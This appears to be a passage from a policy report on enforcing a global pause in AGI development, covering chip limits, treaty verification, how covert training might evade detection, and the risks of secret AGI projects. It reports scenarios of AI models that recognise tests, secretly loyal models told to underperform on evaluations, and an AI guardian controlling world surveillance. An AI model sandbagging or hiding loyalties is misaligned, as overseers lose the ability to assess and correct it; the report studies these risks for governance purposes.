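Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. He says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A project that aimed to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world the whole time that the chips were being used for something else. As states retired the old chips, fewer would be available to such a project.

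The estimate of a decade holds only if training methods don't improve too fast. If the number of chips needed to match Astra halved every year, a violator would need only about 100 chips after ten years. The paper acknowledges this and makes the length of the pause conditional on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Stopping chip production avoids a problem with milder agreements. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that computing power keeps growing during such a pause, even if everyone obeys. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that decided to cheat could reach the level where development stopped, and the less time the others would have to react. A hardwired pause prevents this growth, at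 least for chips that can train AI, by ending their production.

However, it does not stop algorithmic research. Researchers could ask Astra for better training methods on inference-only chips and save the results until the pause ended. Building weights into chips also makes a model harder to correct. If an approved model turned out to have a serious fault, its owner could not retrain it on those chips and might have to replace the chips.

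Eichengreen and colleagues also acknowledge that companies whose models were already on the market would have no new competitors, so governments would have to stop them from abusing their position. They note that some useful research requires training models, and suggest doing it in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers declare their work. Their working paper studies only a plan that the United States and China both want, provided each can check that the other is complying. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest thing to obtain, although he expects a serious AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could change what politicians consider reasonable.

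### The draft international agreement

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues covers training, chips and research. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would ban another training run of that size. Anthropic's June framework would not have covered a run that small.

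Members would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities, and track new ones from the factory. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, together they reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and the banned level of 10^24 in about two years. Somebody with a small private cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but could reach the banned level only slowly.

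The agreement would also prohibit research that would advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine the agreement. For example, a way to train large models across many small, scattered clusters would weaken the 16-chip limit. Interviews and whistleblowers would help members check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a more intrusive method, in which software scans everything people type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of banned research. In the United States, a law against publishing algorithms would probably face a free-speech challenge.

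#### Members and holdouts

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and would add other powerful states as appropriate. They know governments will not adopt the agreement soon, so they propose building up to it in stages. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices inside the chips could later replace some inspections and allow the chips more uses.

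The halt has to be global because a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten people everywhere, as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, explains. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

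States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that was moving towards superintelligence. That threat would be credible against a small country that imports all its chips. A nuclear-armed holdout might doubt it, for the same reasons that weaken deterrence by sabotage. But the coalition would need fewer such threats under the draft than under a policy of sabotage alone, because its most powerful members would have agreed to stop and could cut off a holdout's supplies first.

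Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end America's lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on financial markets. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of this. Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends on how dangerous AGI is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand would probably choose one of the milder designs.

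### Defining what the law forbids

A legal limit on AI can depend on a system's capability, the compute used to train it, or what people build or use it for. GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case. OpenAI launched it with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but in the autumn METR found that leading models still could not design useful tests of AI.

#### By capability

Sanders and Casar's definition could cover Astra or exclude it, depending on what "a broad range" includes. Astra probably matches most people at coding, mathematics, hacking and writing, but it may not match them in the judgement METR tested for. The clause about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

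Another problem is that OpenAI could find out what Astra was able to do only after training it, when the company might already have broken the law. This is a serious defect in a law that carries prison sentences, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. A capability test works better for deciding whether a company may release a finished model, although models that recognise tests make even that decision less reliable.

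#### By compute

Compute is much easier to judge in advance. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second for five months, Astra's training took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit. OpenAI would have known before training began that it would exceed the limit, and an inspector could have seen this from the size of the data centre.

A compute limit is hard to apply to further training of a finished model like Astra. Suppose OpenAI trains Astra for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to make it better at hacking. If the law counts only the new training, this is legal because it is below 10^24, even though it makes the model more dangerous. If the law counts all of Astra's training, OpenAI could not legally train it further, even to stop it from attacking outside computers. The law would have to treat safety training separately, and somebody would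 have to judge whether the training was really for safety.

Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model trained only to forecast the weather could use as much compute as Astra and threaten nobody. And developers can give a small model some of a large one's abilities by training it on the large model's answers, which takes a fraction of the compute.

#### By purpose

Amodei's waiting period depends on the purpose of the work, and other work besides safety research can be hard to tell apart from capability research. If Astra found a way to run models at half the cost, OpenAI could call this a saving for customers. But it would also make training a successor cheaper, because developers run models millions of times when they train them by rewarding good results.

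A ban on trying to build superintelligence would be even easier to avoid. OpenAI could truthfully describe Astra as a product for programmers and scientists. A law that depends on intent can also punish the wrong people, because it could apply to a safety researcher who builds a dangerous model to study it but not to a company that builds one through carelessness.

#### Combining them

The hardwired pause avoids some of these difficulties, because an engineer can examine a chip to find out which operations it performs. But the inference-only chips are allowed to run only approved models, so somebody still has to assess Astra's capabilities to decide whether to approve it.

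A good law would probably combine a compute threshold with capability tests. It could require permission to train a model above the threshold, because both the developer and the regulator can calculate the compute beforehand. Test results could then determine what the company may do with the finished model. The Sanders–Casar bill would be easier to enforce if its pause had a compute threshold, and an agency applying Amodei's fifth principle could use one to choose which models to examine first.

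*ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* proposes an agreement modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Besides forbidding a bomb, that deal limited Iran's equipment and material so that making enough fuel for one would take about a year, long enough for other countries to respond. An AI agreement could likewise limit chips so that a country that broke it would need a long time to build the forbidden system. States would not have to define AGI exactly, but they would have to estimate how far away it was, and experts disagree about that too.

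Any of these limits will need to change as the technology does, so the law must also specify who can change them. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait. Sanders and Casar's proposal would have a department write its own rules, and Scher and colleagues' would let members revise the compute thresholds. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that a government could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A regulator that can tighten a limit quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, and an American president who wants to win a race with China might appoint someone to loosen it.

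## Could a banned AGI project be hidden?

A state that agrees to stop large training runs will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too. How easily a rival could cheat depends first on how much equipment it would have to hide.

### The size of a hidden project

A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In a year, one chip performs

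10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 8,000 chips for a year. With their servers and networking, these chips would draw about 11 megawatts (MW), or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The table gives the same calculation for runs of other sizes. Its last column draws on descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* of data centres of roughly these sizes.

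| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for a year | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1.1 MW | Ordinary chillers, like a hospital's |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 11 MW | More cooling equipment than is normal for a building its size |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | 55 MW | The same, on a larger scale |

The largest run in the table is close in size to Astra's, if OpenAI's 100,000 chips worked at 40 per cent of capacity for five months. Yet 55 MW is about a twentieth of the power of the gigawatt data centres that companies now plan. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a site much like hundreds of others.

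A developer evading the ban could use fewer chips by training for longer. With 2,000 chips drawing about 3 MW, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years. With 32,000 chips, it would take three months but draw about 45 MW. More efficient chips or training methods would reduce all of these figures.

The lower the legal limit on compute, the smaller the sites inspectors have to find. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would be looking for industrial sites. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the limit at 10^24, so an illegal project could fit in a container. But a low limit also leaves a margin for error. A project that exceeded it tenfold might escape notice, but it would still use far less compute than today's frontier developers do. Exceeding it five-hundredfold would require the 55 MW site.

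### The layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks, checking that parties use their declared chips as they say and looking for undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors divide their work similarly. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check those reports and look for secret facilities.

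Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. They limit this claim to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include the 10^26 FLOP run but not the 10^24 FLOP run.

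The table covers these layers and the main supplements.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | New chips that never reach a declared site; owners of most older chips | Chips with no known owner | Researchers have traced most owners; no international register yet |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Smaller or disguised sites | In use |
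| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether a load is AI | Available where utilities cooperate |
| Inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | Needs access more than new technology |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Tampering; chips without the features | Basic versions common, but not yet secure enough |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Chips outside the tapped network | Needs development |
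| Power sensors and reruns | Undeclared work in a declared data centre | Some disguised work | Early research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Violations by loyal or frightened staff | Could start soon |
| Intelligence services | Potentially any violation | Depends on the service and the target | In use, but findings are hard to share |

If each of Baker and colleagues' six verification layers caught only half of all violations, and the layers failed independently, fewer than 2 per cent of violations would escape all six. In practice, some layers would fail together. For example, a state that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

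*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article that builds on its findings concludes that verification is possible but "not trivial".

### Chips already sold

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because inspectors could follow each one from the few factories that make them to the data centre that installs it. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that such tracking would work for projects of any size. States would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

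That first search would be hard. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

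That limit rules out little. The run of 10^26 FLOP needs less than 1 per cent of a million chips, and the run of 5 × 10^26 needs 4 per cent. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025.

Governments could find chips more easily than outside researchers can, because they can demand records and punish owners who fail to register. But the longer new chips go untracked, the more there are to find. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, warns that international tracking "will only become more difficult if delayed."

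### Looking from outside

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible. A data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, or 10 MW, needs rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have so much cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* reports on a program that classified satellite images and recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, so 10 MW is a rough threshold for detection.

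The program's results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although it says the larger site would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. A utility would notice a customer using 11 MW, but could not tell from the load alone that it was training an AI. The utility might also answer to the government that is under suspicion.

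Satellite images can expose false declarations about data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that the images did not always match the announcements. However, both sites were already publicly known, and checking a known site is much easier than finding a secret one.

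Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider whether a state could hide AI chips underwater. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, as much as roughly 600 sealed capsules like the one Microsoft tested on the seabed off Orkney. Submarine cables could carry the power, and seawater would cool the chips. But engineers could not easily reach the chips to repair them, so only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could succeed.

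Heat sensors would probably not find such a site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Building it would be harder to hide. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building the capsules, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, most of which outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues think anyone cheating would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building on land.

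### Inside a declared data centre

A state might be able to hide a banned project in a data centre it had declared for lawful work, without needing a secret building. An inspector can count the chips and see whether they are switched on, but cannot see what they are computing.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to detect a banned project. One is to build security features into chips that could record what each chip had run. This gives the fullest view, but the inspecting state has to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which would be hard for China if the chips are American. Another is a network tap, a separate device vetted by both sides that reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Operators could fit some versions to existing chips.

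The third way combines sensors with accounting. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on computers they trust, to check the results the operator reported. They also use sensors to estimate how much the whole data centre has computed. If the declared work accounts for 60 units of computing and the sensor estimate is 90, the operator has to explain the other 30.

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified with these devices, but expect that cheats could get around the devices until much more research is done. They want funding, pilot programmes and teams of experts who try to defeat the devices. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that much of the ideal technology is not yet feasible, but argue that giving inspectors physical access can often take its place.

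Giving inspectors access is also risky, because they could copy the model weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and several colleagues work, says an ideal verification scheme would show one party that another was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

#### What a power meter can detect

A power meter reveals fewer secrets than an inspector with access to the chips. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using meters to detect this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases.

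They then simulated eight ways in which an operator might disguise the training. The most effective concealed it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs and raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of honest cases. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

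These results come from simulated power readings rather than a real data centre, and any other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, daily checks on 1,000 data centres with no banned training runs would produce about one false alarm a day. A second day of monitoring would not necessarily catch 87 per cent of the runs missed on the first, because a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

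#### Hiding among lawful computing

Kimpson, Baker and Graham reached a less encouraging result in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which examined how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. They measured the power use of Nvidia's A100 chips under different kinds of work. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. A cheat might not reach this upper limit in practice, but one deceptive schedule could hide at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent in the best case.

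In a data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, 5.9 per cent comes to about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, almost twice what the run of 10^26 FLOP would need. If the cheat also had to disguise the rhythm of training, and this took proportionally as much extra computation as in the small-scale tests, those operations would achieve as much as an ordinary run of between 0.5 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. Power meters could therefore make cheating slower and more expensive, but they could not by themselves show that a site of this size was free of banned training.

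An operator may not know everything its own chips are doing, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign inspector would have far less access.

As a last resort, inspectors could have a suspicious site switched off and check that it stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this method as reliable, but the shutdown would also stop lawful use of existing models at the site. The inference-only chips used in a hardwired pause would ease this problem over time.

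### Staff and spies

A large training run needs engineers on hand to keep the chips running, and any of them might reveal the project. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses common reasons to doubt that a company could keep such a project secret. One is that leaks become more likely as more people know about the work and as it becomes more important. Another is that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.

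According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes are simple, have precedents and could start without new technology. How well they work depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. A harsh government can buy or enforce much of that loyalty. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Automation may also make whistleblowing less effective, because a secret project will need fewer people who could expose it if AI does more of the research.

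Intelligence services can look for a project without the host country's permission, but they may struggle to convince others of what they find, because showing the evidence could expose an agent or a hacked computer. The accused state can deny everything, and neutral states have little evidence to judge by. A treaty that allowed inspections at short notice would help, since a state could act on secret information by asking to inspect a particular building.

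### Many small clusters

A cheat could spread the work over many small sites instead of building one data centre. Scher and colleagues' draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speeds assumed earlier, it would take 500 clusters of that size to finish the 10^26 FLOP run in a year, but only five to finish the 10^24 FLOP run in the same time.

If each cluster has a 1 per cent chance of discovery during the year, and finding one exposes the whole operation, then five clusters have a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden, while 500 have less than a 1 per cent chance. Scattering the chips therefore protects a small violation much better than a large one. This calculation assumes that the clusters' chances of discovery are independent, but a cheat with a very good way to hide one cluster might hide all 500 equally well.

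MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers several detection methods together and finds it "highly unlikely" that an operation spread over many sites could stay secret. MIRI also employs the people who drafted the agreement, so it has an interest in showing that this gap is small. In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

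The gap is likely to grow. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that better hardware, and training methods that need less communication between chips, will move large training runs into smaller buildings and even onto consumer graphics chips. There are far too many consumer chips to register the same way, and the paper leaves them out of its analysis.

### How likely and how soon

There has never been an international ban on AI, so there is no record of how long secret projects can stay hidden under one. Nuclear safeguards offer a standard for comparison. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), they aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material.

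Meeting the same standard for AI would depend on how long a project was exposed. If a secret site took four months to build, the record that Finke cites, and then trained a model for a year, other states would have 16 months to find it. They would need about a 13 per cent chance of finding it each month to have a 90 per cent chance overall. If the project used four times as many chips and finished training in three months, they would have only seven months and would need about a 28 per cent chance each month, although the larger site should also be easier to find.

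Outsiders would also have to find the project early enough to respond. If they found it in the fifteenth month, they would have only a few weeks to agree on sanctions or force the site to close. Once training finished, the cheat could copy the weights and move them elsewhere. A project hidden in an existing data centre would skip construction, the stage when outsiders have the best chance of seeing it.

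Whether a 10 per cent chance of missing a project is acceptable depends on what each government fears. In a trust dilemma, where both sides fear losing control, weaker verification may be enough. Eichengreen and colleagues add that a government considering cheating has to weigh the immediate gain against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed.

Governments faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when the two sides negotiating a nuclear test ban proposed different numbers of inspections. War on the Rocks argues that neither number came from technical experts, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could end in a similar compromise, banning only training runs large enough for satellites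 to find.

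## Would it be safer for a careful group to build AGI in secret?

A group that took safety more seriously than its rivals might want to hide its AGI project so that it could work slowly without rivals copying or overtaking it, though people usually associate hidden projects with cheating. Whether this secrecy would make the world safer depends partly on what the group hid.

A project can hide its methods, such as its code, training techniques and model weights. It can also hide its capabilities, meaning what its models can do, or its existence. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights to itself but publishes many of its test results, so it is secretive about methods and fairly open about capabilities. The Manhattan Project hid all three.

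Bostrom (2017) considers several of these choices separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. The table follows his reasoning, except for the last row, which covers something he does not discuss.

| What the project hides | Possible gain for safety | Possible loss for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code and training methods | Rivals cannot copy them, so the leader has more time to be careful | Outsiders cannot find mistakes |
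| Safety methods | Little, unless they reveal other methods | Other projects are less safe |
| Capabilities | Rivals may feel less pressure to hurry | Governments and the public cannot prepare |
| Goals and plans | Little | Rivals trust the project less |
| Its existence | Nobody knows there is a project to race or attack | Nobody can oversee it |

Bostrom thinks developers should share safety methods as long as doing so doesn't give away too much else. He also generally favours openness about goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to race against it. The case for secrecy is strongest for code and training methods.

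### More time to be careful

If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Bostrom considers a leader that needs six months to design and test its controls after the rest of its AI is finished. In a close race, it could lose its lead during those six months. If many rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably proceed without adequate safeguards.

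A developer also needs a large lead over its rivals if safety makes its AI less effective. Suppose a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead could use the slow version while it looked for a better one.

Hiding capabilities might help too, since Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. An impressive demonstration also shows competitors that a goal is achievable and worth paying for.

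Bostrom suggests that a developer could publish its work while advanced AI is far off and stop publishing as it gets close. The early publications would do little to help rivals close the gap in the final race, because rivals would have learned most of that material by then anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes cannot convince others that it will share the benefits of AGI.

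### The AI Nanny

If a careful group finished first, less careful projects would still be under way. Some people therefore want such a group to use its AGI to stop the others. The AGI researcher Goertzel (2011) described an early version of this plan in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He imagined a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots.

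Its programmers would give it the goals of preventing dangerous technologies and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. They would also give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted and how to build it.

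Goertzel argued that halting technology is impractical, that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while it rewrote itself. He also considered a permanent ban on new technologies undesirable. However, a paper from the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, includes a version of the guardian that would prevent runaway machine intelligence forever.

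GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the plan fails, because its purpose is to give people time to solve those problems. Goertzel acknowledged that programmers might specify the nanny's goals badly. He wanted it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood them, but admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

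The plan does not have to be secret. Goertzel thought the most powerful governments could install the nanny together, or that one party could do so "without asking everybody else's permission". But his design would strongly inhibit the AI from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Most people would probably oppose a private group putting a machine in charge of the world, so a group that did this secretly would be breaking the rule it had given its own AI.

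### Working without critics

Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. If a model cannot write a working program, they soon find out, but a flaw in its goals may not show until the model is powerful enough to do serious harm. Outside critics may therefore improve safety research more than capability research.

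Bostrom also expects outsiders to care more about safety, on average, than developers who profit from capability. He notes that the opposite might be true for an exceptionally careful group, since openness would let in less conscientious people. But he warns that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptional whether or not they are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance it has missed a fatal flaw, and that outside reviewers would catch half of such flaws. A reckless rival has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first if the group publishes its methods, and a 15 per cent chance if the group keeps them secret. If the rival finishes first, there is an 80 per cent chance that it causes a disaster.

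| Real chance that the group has missed a fatal flaw | Disaster if it publishes | Disaster if it works in secret | Disaster if it admits reviewers but does not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 29% | 21% |
| 40% | 38% | 46% | 29% |

Secrecy is slightly safer than publication if the group's estimate is right, but considerably more dangerous if the real chance of a flaw is 40 per cent. In that case, the group has also shut out the people most likely to correct its estimate. Either way, it does best to show its methods to reviewers but not to rivals. Bostrom also favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. The example ignores the risk of a leak, which increases with each reviewer.

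Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI then let independent researchers examine its records. A secret project could not have done that without revealing its existence.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer that its system is safe. A safety argument that nobody independent has examined ranks second from the bottom, above only a vague impression that the system is probably safe.

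#### Finding the ideas alone

A hidden group can still read what others publish, but if its rivals also keep their work secret, it has to make all the necessary discoveries itself. Bostrom gives a simple model of this, which he considers too simple to be realistic. An AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate *r* per year. The chance that *n* researchers find all of them within *y* years is

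(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

Suppose a large group has a 63 per cent chance of finding each idea in the time available, and a group a tenth of its size has about a 10 per cent chance. If the AI needs only one idea, the large group is between six and seven times as likely to succeed. If it needs three, the large group has a 25 per cent chance of finding them all and the small one less than 0.1 per cent, so the large group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If every group works in secret, big companies and governments therefore have the advantage, and a small, careful group can compete only if others publish.

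### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were helping to make. Its secrecy kept Germany and Japan from learning enough to interfere.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not work against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

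The secrecy also aroused suspicion. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. If a leading AI company suddenly stopped publishing and its best researchers disappeared from view, rivals could draw a similar conclusion. They might then hurry more than they would if they knew the company's actual progress.

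One successful spy could do more harm to an AGI project than Klaus Fuchs did to Los Alamos when he passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium, and their first test came four years after Hiroshima. A less careful group that stole a finished AGI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, and could remove its safeguards.

#### Who knew, and who could stop it

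Saunders points out that Congress knew little about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman was not fully briefed on the bomb until after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years. The secrecy hid the work from some of the people who should have overseen it more effectively than it hid it from spies. Saunders accepts that secrecy can be legitimate, but thinks a project should meet an extremely high bar before it hides from the legislature. He wants evidence of a specific danger from enemies rather than a general appeal to security.

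The project also continued after its original justification was gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the project's purpose was to end the war with Japan, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

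The scientists who had joined the project to stop Hitler had little say in the decision to use the bomb, though some tried to influence it. Leo Szilárd, whose warnings had helped to start the project, organised a petition asking Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. Saunders reports that the petition never reached the president and that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, looked for evidence of unlawful behaviour by Szilárd.

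Saunders wants anyone in a race to write down in advance what would make them stop, and to keep checking whether the rival is close. Otherwise, Saunders warns, you may "race your own shadow". Secrecy makes both harder. A secret project may not learn that its rivals have given up if they also hide their work, and outsiders cannot hold it to stopping conditions they have never seen.

The comparison has limits because an AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, might not do what its makers intended. Before the first test, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Saunders thinks a similarly precise calculation is probably impossible for AI, so a secret AGI project would have to rely more on judgement, which is where outside criticism is most useful.

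### Power in very few hands

Even if a secret AGI were successfully aligned, the people in charge might misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coup leaders today need soldiers and officials who are willing to help, but with enough capable AI systems and robots, they might need very few people, or none.

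Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three risk factors:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be openly loyal to one leader.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, which they pass on to later generations of AI.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

A secret project meets much of the third condition from the start. Access could shrink further as AI replaces human researchers, until only senior leaders use the best models. Those leaders could tell a model secretly loyal to them to do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. They could then use it to design weapons without employing people who might report them.

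In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government combines frontier AI development into a single project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the human staff with AI systems that obey only him. He has them build secret loyalties into later models, which the military deploys after testing them and finding nothing wrong. When the president moves towards a conflict that the director opposes, robots surround the White House and the director takes over. The scenario assumes technology well beyond today's, but the director need not have planned a coup when he took the job. A group that starts out careful could likewise change its intentions or its leader.

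Openness has political dangers too. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) agrees that fears about concentrating the power to create AGI are justified, but asks which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. Publishing everything would make it less likely that one group monopolised AGI. It would also give dangerous capabilities to more people, and Bostrom worries that a world with many independent AI powers might be unable to coordinate against a catastrophe. Forethought wants developers to share access to their models among several independent parties, but does not ask them to release the most dangerous ones to everyone. It also wants developers to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

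### What a large company can still hide

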